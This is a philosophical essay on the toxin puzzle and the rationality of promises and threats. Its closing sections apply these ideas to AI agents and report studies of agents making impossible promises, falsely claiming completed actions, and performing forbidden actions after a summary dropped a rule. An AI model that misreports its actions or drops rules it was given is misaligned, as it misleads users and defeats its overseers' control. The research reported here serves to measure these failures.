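Derek Parfit defended a position between Kavka's and Gauthier's. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), he argues that it can be rational to give oneself a disposition and still irrational to act on it. Applied to the toxin puzzle, this view accepts the second premise, that Nora will have no good reason to drink, but rejects the fourth. People can sometimes make themselves disposed to do what they consider irrational, although they may need drugs or hypnosis. Nora should hire a hypnotist if the billionaire permits it, and she will be acting irrationally when she later drinks.

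Parfit's main example comes from Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him insane, so that threatening him becomes pointless. While insane, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but it is hard to believe that burning the manuscripts was. Gauthier had objected that the crazy acts are useful because they convince the robber. Parfit therefore adds that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the burning achieves nothing.

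Parfit's example is aimed at an earlier version of Gauthier's view, on which an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that benefits the agent. Parfit had finished his article by 1994 and acknowledged that he had not taken Gauthier's latest work into account. The example is a weaker objection to the version in *Assure and Threaten*, because Nora deliberates about the toxin and then does what she decided to do, whereas the man in Parfit's example never planned to burn anything.

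Parfit's point about timing is harder to answer. He imagines a man stranded on an island with a companion who uses threats to enslave him. The man protects himself by becoming unable to give in to threats. This works until the companion, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. If the disposition once saved the man's life, it has benefited him overall, but that is a poor reason to die rather than give in when a rescue party has just landed. Likewise, Nora's willingness to drink is worth a million dollars at midnight and nothing after ten in the morning. She would be better off if she could drop it at breakfast, so Gauthier needs to explain why she should keep it. He can answer that a person who expects to drop it at breakfast never had the intention. That is correct about what she can intend at midnight, but she still gains nothing by drinking in the afternoon.

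Parfit also questions whether the benefits of believing a theory of rationality could ever support the theory. An early version of Gauthier's case relied on the claim that the ordinary theory of self-interest recommends believing Gauthier's theory instead. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection that if the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the ordinary theory is false, its recommendation is worthless. Gauthier accepted that a demon who rewarded people for false beliefs about rationality would not make those beliefs true.

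Levy attacks the principle that if it is rational to intend an act in foreseen circumstances, it is rational to perform the act when those circumstances arise, whatever the agent then prefers. The principle avoids crude bootstrapping, in which A makes it rational to flood its cellar merely by deciding to, because only a rational intention counts. But Levy sees no reason why a rational intention should make the act rational. Tonight A compares $900,000 with nothing, and tomorrow it compares $900,000 with a million. Gauthier judges plans by comparing their outcomes, so he should judge acts the same way unless he can show otherwise.

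That last step is only a presumption, since someone can consistently judge plans by their results and judge acts by the plans they belong to. But Levy is right that Gauthier has to defend combining these two standards. Gauthier's defence is that people who deliberate this way do better. Parfit and Levy can agree with that and still deny that every act these people perform is rational.

Levy also considers whether Nora's intention could bind her as a promise to herself, and he thinks it could not. She made the supposed promise to get rich, and by the afternoon it has served its purpose, so breaking it harms nobody. Any practical force it still has must be weighed against a day of pain that she can avoid without losing anything. Kavka had allowed for people who take pride in never releasing themselves from such promises. They could earn the million, but only because they would lose something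 they value by not drinking.

The philosopher David Lewis held a similar view about deterrence. He thought it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to do so. Gauthier objected that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit answered that the policy requires only the intention, and that the acts are its unwelcome side effects. In the same way, Nora has to intend to drink the toxin to get the money, but she doesn't have to drink it.

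In the promise game, B needs to know only that A will return the help, not whether doing so would be rational or a useful form of irrationality. That distinction matters to A if A chooses actions by working out which ones are rational. An agent convinced by Gauthier can simply decide to return the help, while one convinced by Parfit may need some other way to get itself to do so.

### Bratman's test of later regret

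In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), Bratman rejects Gauthier's conclusion but wants to explain how people can rationally stand by a plan when tempted. According to Holton's *Strength of Will* (2009), Bratman accepts a "linking principle": when deliberating, a person should not settle on an intention if she expects that abandoning it will be rational when the time comes. This is close to Kavka's fourth premise, but it concerns what people can rationally intend rather than what they are able to intend.

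The principle causes trouble if the rational choice is always whatever the person ranks highest when she acts. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) describes someone who wants to work after dinner and so has a policy of drinking only one glass of wine. At dinner she always comes to prefer a second glass, just this once. If her ranking at dinner settles what is rational, she can foresee that she should abandon the policy, so she can't rationally adopt it. Gauthier and McClennen avoid this by giving authority to the earlier plan. Holton worries that this leaves too little for the person to decide when she acts, as though she were a machine locked into its programme.

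Bratman's solution is to ask how she will see the matter afterwards. He supports sticking with the plan if two conditions hold at its end:

- If she stuck with it, she would be glad.
- If she abandoned it, she would regret having done so.

The one-glass policy passes this test because after dinner the drinker will be glad if she stopped at one glass, and if she had a second she will regret it because her work is unfinished. Bratman argues that someone who plans over time identifies with how she will later see things, so foreseeing this regret can take away a temporary preference's usual authority.

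Nora's plan fails both conditions. If she drinks, she will spend the evening ill, with a million dollars she would have had anyway. If she doesn't drink, she will be rich and well, with nothing to regret. It is therefore rational for her to abandon the plan, and because she can see this at midnight, the linking principle rules out forming the intention. She may bitterly regret not having earned the million, but she would be regretting her failure to intend to drink rather than her failure to drink.

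Gauthier could say that a drinker looks back on the whole plan with satisfaction, since she is $900,000 better off than if she had refused the offer. Bratman's test instead compares the two ways of finishing a plan after its benefit has been received. That seems the right comparison for someone deciding what to do in the afternoon, but it also counts against A honoring its promise in the promise game. If A keeps its week and has no feelings about B, it will have 3 instead of 2 and nothing to regret. The test therefore supports promise-keeping only by agents who would mind having broken their word.

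Holton doubts that the test is right even for plans that pay off. His example is Yuri, who loves both Tonia and Lara and vows undying commitment to whichever he is with, so everyone loses trust in him. He would do well to choose one of them and persist. But if he is contented by nature, he won't regret changing his mind, and if he is discontented, he won't be glad he stuck to his choice. So persisting can be rational even when a plan fails the test. That doesn't help Nora much, because Yuri still gains by persisting, while she has already collected everything her plan could bring.

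### Someone who could win the money

In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Alfred Mele (1992) rejects the fourth premise outright. He describes Fred, who puts the toxin in his afternoon tea and arranges to forget that it is there. At midnight, Fred intends to drink the toxin unintentionally the next day while enjoying his tea. He has a reason to drink the tea but none to drink the toxin. Fred breaks the billionaire's rule against forgetting, so he is not paid. But if he can have this intention, then the billionaire's rules, and not only the nature of intention, keep Nora from being paid.

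Ted keeps to the rules. An evil genius makes sure that Ted drinks any non-fatal liquid toxin near him, by trickery or in his sleep if necessary, so Ted can only choose whether to drink it intentionally. He also never loses an intention unless he deliberately gives it up. When the billionaire makes his offer, Ted reasons that he will drink the toxin anyway, so he may as well intend to. Tomorrow he will have no reason to give up the intention, since that would not spare him the illness. He goes to bed confident that he will drink, and he earns the million.

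Mele concludes that the real obstacle is a belief, because a person cannot intend to do something while convinced that she won't even try to do it. Ordinary people know that they will have no reason to drink, and they infer that they won't try. Ted also knows that he will have no reason to drink, but in his case it doesn't follow that he won't try.

In *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, Rudy-Hiller (2019) agrees that Ted can win but thinks that reasons still explain why others can't. He separates reasons that justify an act from motives that explain it. Nothing justifies Ted's drinking, but his peculiar situation gives him a motive that can explain it. Nora expects to have neither a justification nor such a motive. Rudy-Hiller argues that a person cannot intend an act if she believes she will lack any motive that could explain her doing it intentionally. This also allows for weak-willed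 people, who often intend things they think they have no good reason to do.

Rudy-Hiller also describes cases in which people form intentions for the sake of having them. Someone might choose between two equally good restaurants tonight so that she can stop thinking about dinner and prepare for an exam. This is unproblematic because she also has reasons to eat at the restaurant she picks. A reward for intending causes trouble only when the person expects to have no motive to act as intended.

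On either account, part of Nora's difficulty is predicting what she will do. If she were confident, for whatever reason, that she would follow through, she could form the intention. She would have that confidence if she were resolute and knew it, but being persuaded by Gauthier's argument for one evening probably would not be enough.

### Repeated offers and imperfect scanners

Suppose the billionaire returns every week, but only to people who drank the week before. Drinking costs Nora $100,000 but also earns her another chance at a million, so she has an ordinary reason to drink. If she knows which offer will be the last, however, she will have nothing to gain by drinking that week, so on Kavka's view she can't earn that week's million. Drinking the week before would then get her only a worthless offer, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier week, back to the first, as it did when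 A and B played the Prisoner's Dilemma twice.

If the billionaire will return whether or not Nora drinks, drinking earns her no further offers. But her own record may still affect what she can intend. If she took the money last week and didn't drink, she will find it harder to believe that she will drink this week. Holton discusses a similar suggestion by the psychiatrist George Ainslie, that people resist temptation by thinking that if they hold out now, they will hold out in future. Holton asks whether such thoughts are accurate. They might be for Nora, in which case drinking this week would be worth the illness because it preserves her ability to earn next week's million.

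The scanner could also make mistakes. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, replaces it with a lie detector and cites estimates that current methods correctly identify 70% to 80% of true statements and a similar share of lies. With a detector that is right 75% of the time in both cases, and the same $100,000 cost of illness, Nora's prospects are:

| What Nora does | Expected value |
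|---|---|
| Admits that she does not intend to drink | $0 |
| Pretends to intend it | $250,000 |
| Intends to drink, and drinks whether or not she is paid | $650,000 |
| Intends to drink, then changes her mind | $750,000 |

The course with the highest figure is again one she can't plan to follow. Wapner finds that his own model recommends an irrational action, and he draws a conclusion about intention from this failure. A model that treats intending to drink and drinking as independent moves leaves out the connection between them that creates the puzzle.

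Nora can now bluff, but genuine resolve still serves her better. Sincerity raises her chance of payment by the detector's accuracy on true statements plus its accuracy on lies, minus 1. That increase is 0.5 if both accuracies are 75%, and 0.1 if both are 55%. An increase of 0.1 is worth $100,000, which only just covers the illness, so with a less accurate detector Nora would do better to pretend.

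An imperfect detector also creates a problem for Gauthier. Even if Nora sincerely intends to drink, she has a one-in-four chance of not being paid, and drinking would then leave her worse off than if she had never formed the intention. Gauthier does not think a rational agent must carry out a commitment in that case. But if Nora knows tonight that she would drop the plan if unpaid, she intends to drink only if she is paid, which is not the intention the billionaire wants.

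This problem does not arise in the promise game, because A promises to return the help only if B gives it. If B wrongly doubts a sincere A and refuses to help, A gets 0 and owes nothing. Suppose B judges A's sincerity with the same accuracy whether A is honest or lying, and helps whenever it judges A sincere. At 75% accuracy, a sincere A expects 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, and a bluffing A expects 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. A does better by being sincere whenever B is right more than 60% of the time.

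## Why promises and threats differ for a rational agent

If B is a good judge of sincerity, A does better with a sincere promise than with a bluff. But A can promise sincerely only if it expects to have enough reason to return the help after B helps. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier proposes a test for when an agent has such a reason. His test supports most promises and rejects most threats, even though both require the agent to act against its interest when the time comes.

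### The harvest and the lane

Gauthier's example of a promise is the exchange of help between two farmers in the promise game. He takes the role of A and adds details that remove the usual motives for keeping his word. After the harvest he will sell his farm and retire to Florida, where he is unlikely to meet anyone who knows what he did. He neither likes nor dislikes his neighbour. He is also a poor liar, and the neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. He calls his offer an "assurance" to keep the moral associations of promising out of an argument about rationality.

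For A to promise sincerely, its reason for returning the help must be the stronger one both when it promises and when it acts. If A's reasons changed weight over time, it might care most when promising that returning the help belongs to the best course it can choose, but care more a week later that it would do better to keep its week. Gauthier replies that A would foresee this shift, and so could not sincerely promise in the first place.

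In his example of a threat, a lane connects two farms to the public road. B's farm lies beyond A's, and they have always shared the upkeep of the stretch that both use. B now proposes to stop contributing, reasoning that A needs the lane and will maintain it anyway. A threatens to let the lane fall apart. The players rank the outcomes as they do in the threat game, with the lane in place of the pump.

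Like Schelling, Gauthier doesn't count a warning as a threat if the speaker would be no worse off for carrying it out. He adds that threats and promises differ in timing. An agent makes a threat hoping never to have to carry it out, but once a promise has worked, the agent still has to keep it.

### Two tests that go wrong

A sincere commitment must restrict what A may later choose. Gauthier calls an act "intentionally compatible" with an agent's earlier acts if the agent could have performed those earlier acts intentionally while intending to do this one. Staying home after buying a plane ticket to Boston is compatible with buying it, since people can buy tickets they don't intend to use. But A could not have sincerely promised to return the help while intending to keep its week, so keeping its week is incompatible with the promise.

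Under the simplest test, an agent should choose the best act compatible with everything it has done before, so every sincere promise would bind. Gauthier rejects this test because it would make even foolish promises binding. Suppose he sincerely promises to meet someone tomorrow, come what may, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an interview that matters greatly to his future. Missing the meeting would only slightly inconvenience the other person. Breaking the promise is surely rational, but under this test he would have to keep it.

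Letting only *rational* earlier acts restrict the agent would free him from the mistaken promise to meet, but also from too many other promises. Suppose Gauthier offers $100 for an object when he should have known that its owner would gladly take $50. The owner hands it over, and can neither make him pay nor damage his reputation if he doesn't. Offering so much was a mistake, so under this rule he may pay nothing. A seller who knew that he reasoned this way would be foolish to deal with him, and they would miss a trade that both wanted.

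Both commitments were mistakes, but only the promise to meet leaves him worse off than if he had made no commitment. If the object is worth $120 to him, for example, paying $100 still leaves him $20 better off than if he had made no offer.

### Comparing with no commitment

Gauthier builds his own test on this difference. When an agent reaches the point of acting on a commitment, it should:

1. Estimate how well its life will go if it takes the best act compatible with the commitment.
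2. Estimate how well its life would have gone if it had made no commitment of this kind.
3. Act on the commitment if the first estimate is at least as high as the second. Otherwise, ignore the commitment and do whatever is best from now on.

The second estimate describes a past the agent can no longer choose. It also leaves out any better commitment the agent might have made, which is why the seller can count on the full $100. An agent that ignores a commitment may still have an ordinary reason to keep it. If Gauthier had offered $100 on a whim for something he didn't want, he should still pay if reneging would do more than $100 of damage to his reputation.

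The test gives an answer for each of the four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A has promised to cooperate if B cooperates first. In the demand game, A has bound itself to demand 60, B has also demanded 60, and A can still back down to 40.

| A's commitment | If A carries it out | If A does not | If A had made none | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return B's help | 2 | 3 | 0 | carry out |
| Cooperate after B has cooperated | 2 | 3 | 1 | carry out |
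| Switch off the pump after B has stopped paying | 0 | 1 | 1 | drop |
| Demand 60 when B has demanded 60 | 10 | 40 | 40 | drop |

The promise to return the help passes because keeping it leaves A with 2 instead of 0. The threat fails because carrying it out leaves A with 0 instead of 1. A hard bargaining position fails the same way when the other side also takes one.

A can't sincerely promise to do something while leaving open whether to do it. Gauthier argues that if A plans to consider keeping its week when the time comes, it already intends to keep it if that proves best. That intention rules out a sincere promise just as a plan to cheat would. A therefore has to exclude some options from its later deliberation, as Bratman's filter of admissibility does.

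If B knows that A reasons this way, B helps with the harvest and both get 2. But B also stops paying for the pump, because A can't sincerely threaten to do something it knows it will have good reason not to do. A then gets 1, when a threat that B believed would have brought it 3. The test therefore makes A a good partner but also lets others free ride on it. Gauthier, who had defended nuclear deterrence in print more than once, found this result somewhat embarrassing but not entirely unwelcome.

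### Gambling on a threat

The threat can look worthwhile in advance. If it works, with probability *p*, A gets 3. If it fails, A floods its own cellar and gets 0. A's expected payoff is therefore 3*p*, which is more than the 1 it gets without threatening whenever *p* is greater than one third. At *p* = 0.9, for example, it is 2.7. B would always give in if it fully believed the threat and understood its own payoffs, so *p* is below 1 only if B may doubt the threat, miscalculate or be stubborn. But if the threat fails, under Gauthier's test A should drop it, and since A knows this beforehand, it can't sincerely make the threat.

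Gauthier's earlier theory allowed the threat, because it held that an agent should carry out a threat if the decision to make it still seemed right given what the agent knew at the time. He gave this up because when a threat fails, the agent learns that making it was not the best course after all. If A floods the cellar anyway, it disregards what it has just learned. When B accepts a promise and helps, A learns no such thing, because the promise has brought about what A wanted.

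This argument also rules out some useful promises. In another of Gauthier's examples, how much A would lose by returning the help depends on chance, and A finds out before it has to act.

| What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| B does not help | 5 | 9 |
| B helps, A returns the help, and A is lucky (80%) | 8 | 10 |
| B helps, A returns the help, and A is unlucky (20%) | 0 | 10 |
| B helps and A does not return the help | 10 | 0 |

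An unconditional promise is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to A, compared with 5 if B doesn't help. But if A is unlucky, keeping the promise leaves it with 0, when it would have had 5 without B's help, so by the test A should break its word. A can therefore sincerely promise to return the help only if it is lucky. That promise is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to B, which gets 9 by not helping, so B refuses.

In *Pragmatic Rationality and Risk*, Finkelstein (2013) finds the same difficulty in risky promises that Gauthier found in deterrent threats. She considers whether theories like Gauthier's could avoid it by counting a chance of benefit as a benefit. An unlucky A would then have received an 80% chance of 8 in return for its promise. But an A whose threat failed also had a chance of 3, so a theory that avoids the difficulty for risky promises in this way may well avoid it for threats too.

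### Policies of threatening

Gauthier's own solution is to judge a commitment as part of a policy. A firm might have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. Retaliating on a particular occasion may lose money, even after accounting for the effect on the firm's reputation. But it is still rational if the policy has left the firm better off than it would have been without it.

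Suppose that A shares pumps with ten neighbours, threatens all of them, and succeeds with seven. If it carries out the three failed threats, it gets 7 × 3 = 21. Without a policy of threatening, it would have had 10, so carrying out the failed threats now passes the test. A could have had 24 by letting the three neighbours off, but this matters no more than the 3 it could have had by breaking its promise over the harvest. Carrying out a threat can still fail the test if too few of the others work. If only three of the first nine threats work and A carries out the other six, it has 9 when it comes to the last neighbour. If the tenth threat also fails, flooding that neighbour's cellar would leave A with 9 instead of the 10 it would have had without the policy, so it should let the neighbour off.

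Gauthier excludes what he calls "apocalyptic" threats, which would bring disaster on the agent if they failed. Suppose one of A's threats has a 99.9% chance of working, which would gain A 3, but carrying it out would leave A 500 worse off. Its expected value is 0.999 × 3 − 0.001 × 500, or about 2.5, so in advance it looks much better than not threatening. But if it failed, A's gains from the other neighbours could not make up for the loss of 500. A would refuse to carry it out, and so can't sincerely make it. His exclusion covers the kind of nuclear threat he had once defended.

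He also doubts that threat policies would survive among fully rational agents, because it may be rational to adopt a policy of resisting threats. If a neighbour never gives in, *p* is 0, and A gains nothing by threatening and loses the 1 it could have had. Promises don't seem to depend on the other party being less than fully rational.

Parfit questions whether past gains can justify a present loss. He finds some appeal in the idea that people who have gained from being trustworthy should stay trustworthy when it becomes a burden, but he sees little sense in the same idea for threats. He asks why an agent whose policy depended on its willingness to carry out a disastrous threat should remain faithful to that policy now. Anyone who accepts Gauthier's reasoning about promises needs an answer, because the ten pumps and the harvest have the same structure. The most obvious difference is that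 B has done something for A in the harvest, but Gauthier has deliberately set gratitude and fairness aside.

Gauthier concedes that he has not fully reconciled an agent's reasons with its aim. An apocalyptic threat might be someone's only way to avoid serious misfortune, but on his account a rational person can't make such a threat. On his earlier account she could, but if the threat failed, she would have to carry it out even though she could foresee the disaster. What she can reasonably expect changes as events unfold, and he thinks no account of reasons can guarantee that acting on them will look best from every point in her life.

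### MacIntosh's objection

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argues that no consistent theory can allow promises but forbid threats. He thinks Gauthier's old and new theories end up supporting neither, and that the right theory supports both.

MacIntosh notes that A gives up 1 both when it keeps its promise and when it carries out its threat. If it is mysterious how a rational agent could knowingly make the second sacrifice, the first is mysterious too. A promise-keeper is at least better off than if it had never promised. But an agent that refuses to threaten also makes a sacrifice, at the start. If a threat would work 95% of the time, A gives up an expected payoff of 2.85 for a certain payoff of 1. MacIntosh suspects that agents in Gauthier's revised theory choose intentions by avoiding the worst possible outcome, whereas in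 his earlier theory they chose them by expected payoff.

MacIntosh next argues that Gauthier's commitments don't last. Gauthier judges a way of deliberating by how much the agent gains from using it. Once B has helped with the harvest, A gains most from a way of deliberating on which it keeps its week instead of helping B in return. A should therefore switch to it, and B, foreseeing this, won't help. In correspondence, Gauthier answered that an agent liable to switch never had the most advantageous way of deliberating, because others would know that its commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees, but he doubts that A's way of deliberating can be stable while A still wants exactly what it wanted before. The dispute depends on whether A should review its way of deliberating when it acts. If A also applies Gauthier's test in that review, the earlier promise still counts and A has no reason to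 switch. MacIntosh would ask why A, which still aims for its life to go well, should apply the test there.

MacIntosh's main charge is that Gauthier's theory contradicts itself. Suppose A could have a hypnotist make it want to punish neighbours who stop paying. Seeing the hypnotist would improve A's prospects, so under the theory it is rational. But the visit would also give A an intention to do something that, given A's present aims, is irrational under the theory. MacIntosh concludes that the visit must also be irrational under the theory.

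That conclusion depends on the further assumption that if A can't rationally decide on an act, it also can't rationally use other means to make itself intend that act. Parfit rejects this assumption because he thinks it can be rational to make oneself irrational. Gauthier can't easily reject it, because he wanted an account on which rational people need not outwit themselves. So the hypnotist example shows that Gauthier's agent will sometimes want to get around its own rationality, though it may not show a contradiction.

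MacIntosh's solution is for the agent to change its aims before it commits itself. Suppose A comes to value carrying out its threats for their own sake, so that doing so is worth an extra 2 to it. Switching off the pump then brings it 0 + 2 = 2, more than the 1 it gets by paying alone. If A valued keeping its promises in the same way, returning the help would be worth 4 instead of 2, more than the 3 it gets by keeping the week. Any added value above 1 is enough in either game. A's original aims favour the change because the change makes B likely to cooperate. Once A has changed, it has no reason to change back, since that would stop it from doing what it now wants.

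The new aims can be narrow. MacIntosh imagines a national leader who wants to minimise all harm and can deter a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. She comes to want to minimise all harm except what she would inflict in carrying out a deterrent threat. If she learns that no threat could have influenced her attacker, the new desire gives her no reason to retaliate. This limit is humane, but it gives attackers a reason to seem impossible to deter.

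It is less clear that anyone could change their aims just because they would benefit from doing so. As Kavka observed, people can't change their beliefs for a reward. MacIntosh argues that desires are different. He follows Hume in holding that no desire is rational or irrational in itself, so an agent can have no better reason to adopt a desire than that having it serves the desires it already has. He claims that a fully rational agent's desires would change in this way without a hypnotist, just as its beliefs change with the evidence. He suggests that children go through something similar when their parents, who can see what they want, won't trust them with treats until they come to care about sharing for its own sake.

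If A's aims do change, switching off the pump no longer goes against its interests. When A tells B that it will switch off the pump, it is only reporting what it would want to do, like the man in Schelling's essay who says he will fight if attacked. The change of aims commits A, and B needs some way of knowing that it has happened.

Some internal commitments may work without giving the agent a reason to act. Mintoff discusses Howard Sobel's suggestion that a person could make a decision irrevocable by sheer will, as if she had handcuffed herself to the stove to avoid answering the door. Such a decision would bind her to a threat as firmly as to a promise. Mintoff objects that it would not be an intention, because someone in handcuffs may still struggle to reach the door, can't reconsider, and doesn't need to plan how to stay where she is. He is more sympathetic to an idea he takes from Scott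 Shapiro, in which a person forms an ordinary intention that then keeps her from considering the reasons against it. An agent that worked this way could carry out a threat without considering whether the threat passed Gauthier's test.

### What the agent compares

Gauthier's result depends on comparing the outcome of a commitment with what would have happened without one. Other comparisons give other answers.

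| How A judges its commitment | Promise game, after B has helped | Threat game, after B has stopped paying |
|---|---|---|
| Against the best it can do now | 2 against 3: break it | 0 against 1: drop it |
| Against having made no commitment (Gauthier's test) | 2 against 0: keep it | 0 against 1: drop it |
| By its prospects when A made it (Gauthier's earlier view) | 2 against 0: keep it | 3*p* against 1: carry it out if *p* is above one third |

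The threat fails the first two comparisons by the same numbers because a failed threat leaves A where it would have been without the threat, with B no longer paying. This isn't true of every threat. Suppose that without the threat B would have stopped paying and also drained its own cellar into A's, leaving A with −1. The threat stops B from draining its cellar into A's, but B still stops paying. If A now switches off the pump, it gets 0, more than the −1 it would have had if it had never made the threat. Under Gauthier's test, A should carry out the threat, although it would get 1 by paying for the pump alone.

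Gauthier's test can also make an extorted promise binding. Schelling's kidnapped prisoner wanted to promise silence in return for his release. If he keeps quiet afterwards, he is still better off than if he had promised nothing and stayed captive, so under Gauthier's test he should keep quiet. A kidnapper who knew that he reasoned this way could safely let him go. That helps the prisoner once he has been caught, but it also makes him a more attractive target.

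The result also depends on how much a single policy covers, and Gauthier gives no rule for this. Suppose A has one policy of always doing what it said it would do, covering both the harvest and the pump. A returns B's help with the harvest and gets 2, then carries out its failed threat over the pump and gets 0. Without commitments, it would have got 0 from the harvest and 1 from the pump. Its total of 2 beats 1, so the policy passes Gauthier's test even though the threat left A worse off. A policy of keeping promises and dropping failed threats would have brought it 3, but Gauthier's test doesn't require an agent to have chosen the best commitment available. If it did, the buyer could refuse to pay his $100. So B can't dismiss a threat just because it knows A uses Gauthier's test. B also has to know whether A treats the threat as a separate commitment or as part of a general practice of keeping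 its word.

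## The kinds of commitment an AI agent can make

Now suppose A and B are AI agents running the two farms. B still has to judge whether A will return its help, but A differs from Gauthier's farmer in ways that affect the answer. The company that trained A can retrain it, and the farmer it works for gives it orders and can switch it off. A's memory of its promise is text that someone else can edit. But A can also bind itself in ways a human farmer can't, for instance by running inside software that refuses to carry out certain instructions.

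Six things can bind such an agent to a commitment. In the table below, "context" means the text a language model reads each time it acts. The toxin column applies the billionaire's rules, which forbid outside incentives, hypnosis and forgetting.

| What holds the commitment in place | Who can undo it | How another party could check it | Would it earn the toxin money? | Promises or threats? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
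| Nothing beyond a bare announcement | The agent, at no cost | Check that the agent at least has the means to act | No | Neither |
| A plan in the agent's context or memory | The agent, and anyone who can edit the text | Read the stored text, if the owner allows it | Only if the agent doesn't expect to reopen the plan | Both, weakly |
| A decision procedure that honours earlier plans | The developer, by changing the procedure | Read the code, or infer the procedure from past conduct | Yes | Mostly promises under Gauthier's test, both under updateless decision theory |
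| Changed preferences or a trained disposition | The developer, by retraining | Test the model or examine its training | Yes, if the agent had the disposition before the offer | Either or both, depending on the training |
| Removal of options, such as locked code, escrow or a subagent with fixed instructions | Whoever holds the keys, and sometimes nobody | Inspect the lock or the escrow account | No, the rules forbid it | Both |
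| Enforcement by others | The enforcer, or the other party by not complaining | Look at the enforcer's powers and record | No, the rules forbid it | Mostly promises |

Many commitments will combine several of these. For example, A could write its promise into its memory and put down a deposit, while its owner could still be sued.

### Promises without the means to keep them

A bare announcement can fail whatever the agent's incentives, because the agent may have no way of doing what it said. A chatbot that offers to send a reminder tomorrow may not run again until the user next writes to it. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for promises of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or surrounding software can carry out. The agent may lack the right tool, not be running at the right time, or have promised something on behalf of a person it can't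 instruct. Anyone who knows the agent's setup can spot an empty commitment as soon as the agent makes it, whereas a broken promise comes to light only later.

The researchers collected 293 requests that invite such promises, such as asking for a reminder to pay the rent or for news when a piece of software finishes running. They sent each request to four small open models (8 to 14 billion parameters) in five setups, without telling the models what they could do between messages. An automated checker counted a reply as a failure if the model

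- promised something its setup made impossible,
- promised something possible but didn't make the tool call it required, or
- claimed to have done something it had not done.

| What the agent had | Replies that failed |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and a calculator | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory that lasts between sessions | 28.8% |
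| Basic tools and a way to alert human staff | 23.7% |

OpenAI's much larger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies when it had no tools. It declined openly or told the user another way to get the result in 81.6%.

The 45.9% rate is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers wrote just over half of the requests from templates, and models without tools failed on these about twice as often as on requests taken from voice-assistant commands (51.7% against 26.2%). The checker also tends to flag harmless replies. Even if we count every reply of the kind that human annotators disputed as harmless, the rate without tools is at least 31.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the tests, including its own, but its lead over the small models is too large for self-judging to explain easily.

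Tang and colleagues also tried three remedies. The first was to tell the small models what they could and couldn't do after a reply. This cut failures from 45.9% to 25.0% when the models had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. A stricter instruction, to call the right tool or decline, removed most failures when the models had no tools. With a scheduler, it lowered the failure rate by only 4.4 points, and the models refused more reminders that they could have set. Having the model rewrite each flagged reply worked better with a scheduler, lowering the rate by 12.5 points with few extra refusals. The rewrites did this by taking back the promise, since none of the remedies made the models use the scheduler reliably.

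B can protect itself against an empty promise by asking for the record of the tool call that booked A's harvester for next week. A real booking shows that A will be running and have a machine. It doesn't show that A will use the machine on B's field, because A can reconsider when the scheduler wakes it. Measuring how often models break promises they could keep requires a different kind of experiment.

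### Plans that the agent may lose

A plan in an agent's context can guide the agent only while the plan stays there. When a long task outgrows the context, the software around the model usually has the model write a summary and continue from that alone, which engineers call compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured what these summaries omit. In one test, agents had to recreate an existing program under three rules: they could not copy it, use the internet or build on the original. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the rules, and the tenth omitted about two.

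When real sessions between programmers and coding agents were compacted into summaries, instructions about how to work or what to leave alone were lost around six times more often than descriptions of what to build. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can reread its own files to see what it was building, whereas the rules often exist only in the conversation. A's promise to B would be just as vulnerable, since A couldn't tell from a half-harvested field that it owed B a week.

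*Governance Decay* (2026) shows that agents that reliably refused a forbidden action while the rule was in their context performed it after a summary dropped the rule. Their refusals depended on the stored text rather than on a lasting disposition. Whoever writes or edits the summary can therefore release the agent from its commitment, perhaps unintentionally. An agent could guard against this by keeping its promises in a separate file and rereading it before any important action.

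To keep a promise, an agent must both remember it and act on it at the right moment. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested eight models in a simulated week, during which they had to carry out 81 deferred tasks, such as taking medicine at nine in the evening, alongside everyday activities. The best of eight ways of setting up the agents scored 65.1% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and mistimed tasks. A setup in which the agent kept a running to-do list scored 62.8% and produced the fewest false alarms of any competitive setup.

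The hardest tasks were those whose cue appeared only if the agent thought to look for it, for example in an inbox. The best setup carried out 15.8% of these, excluding tasks that needed only a look at the clock. This is a serious weakness for conditional commitments, because an agent that has threatened to switch off the pump if B stops paying has to notice that B has stopped. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, and *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) reports better performance from a memory system that tracks pending objectives and decides when to act on them.

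### Updateless decision theory

Some decision procedures would lead an agent to keep its word even without a stored plan. Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy it would have been best to choose beforehand, where a policy assigns an action to every situation the agent might face. The theory comes from Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong about how an AI with access to its own source code should choose its outputs.

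McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the procedure in two steps. Before receiving any input, the agent works out the expected value of every policy *f*:

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

The sum runs over every possible history *E* of the world. M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of that history if the agent follows *f*, and U(*E*) is how much the agent values it. The agent picks the policy with the highest total. When an input arrives, it performs the action that this policy assigns to the input, without checking whether the action still looks best.

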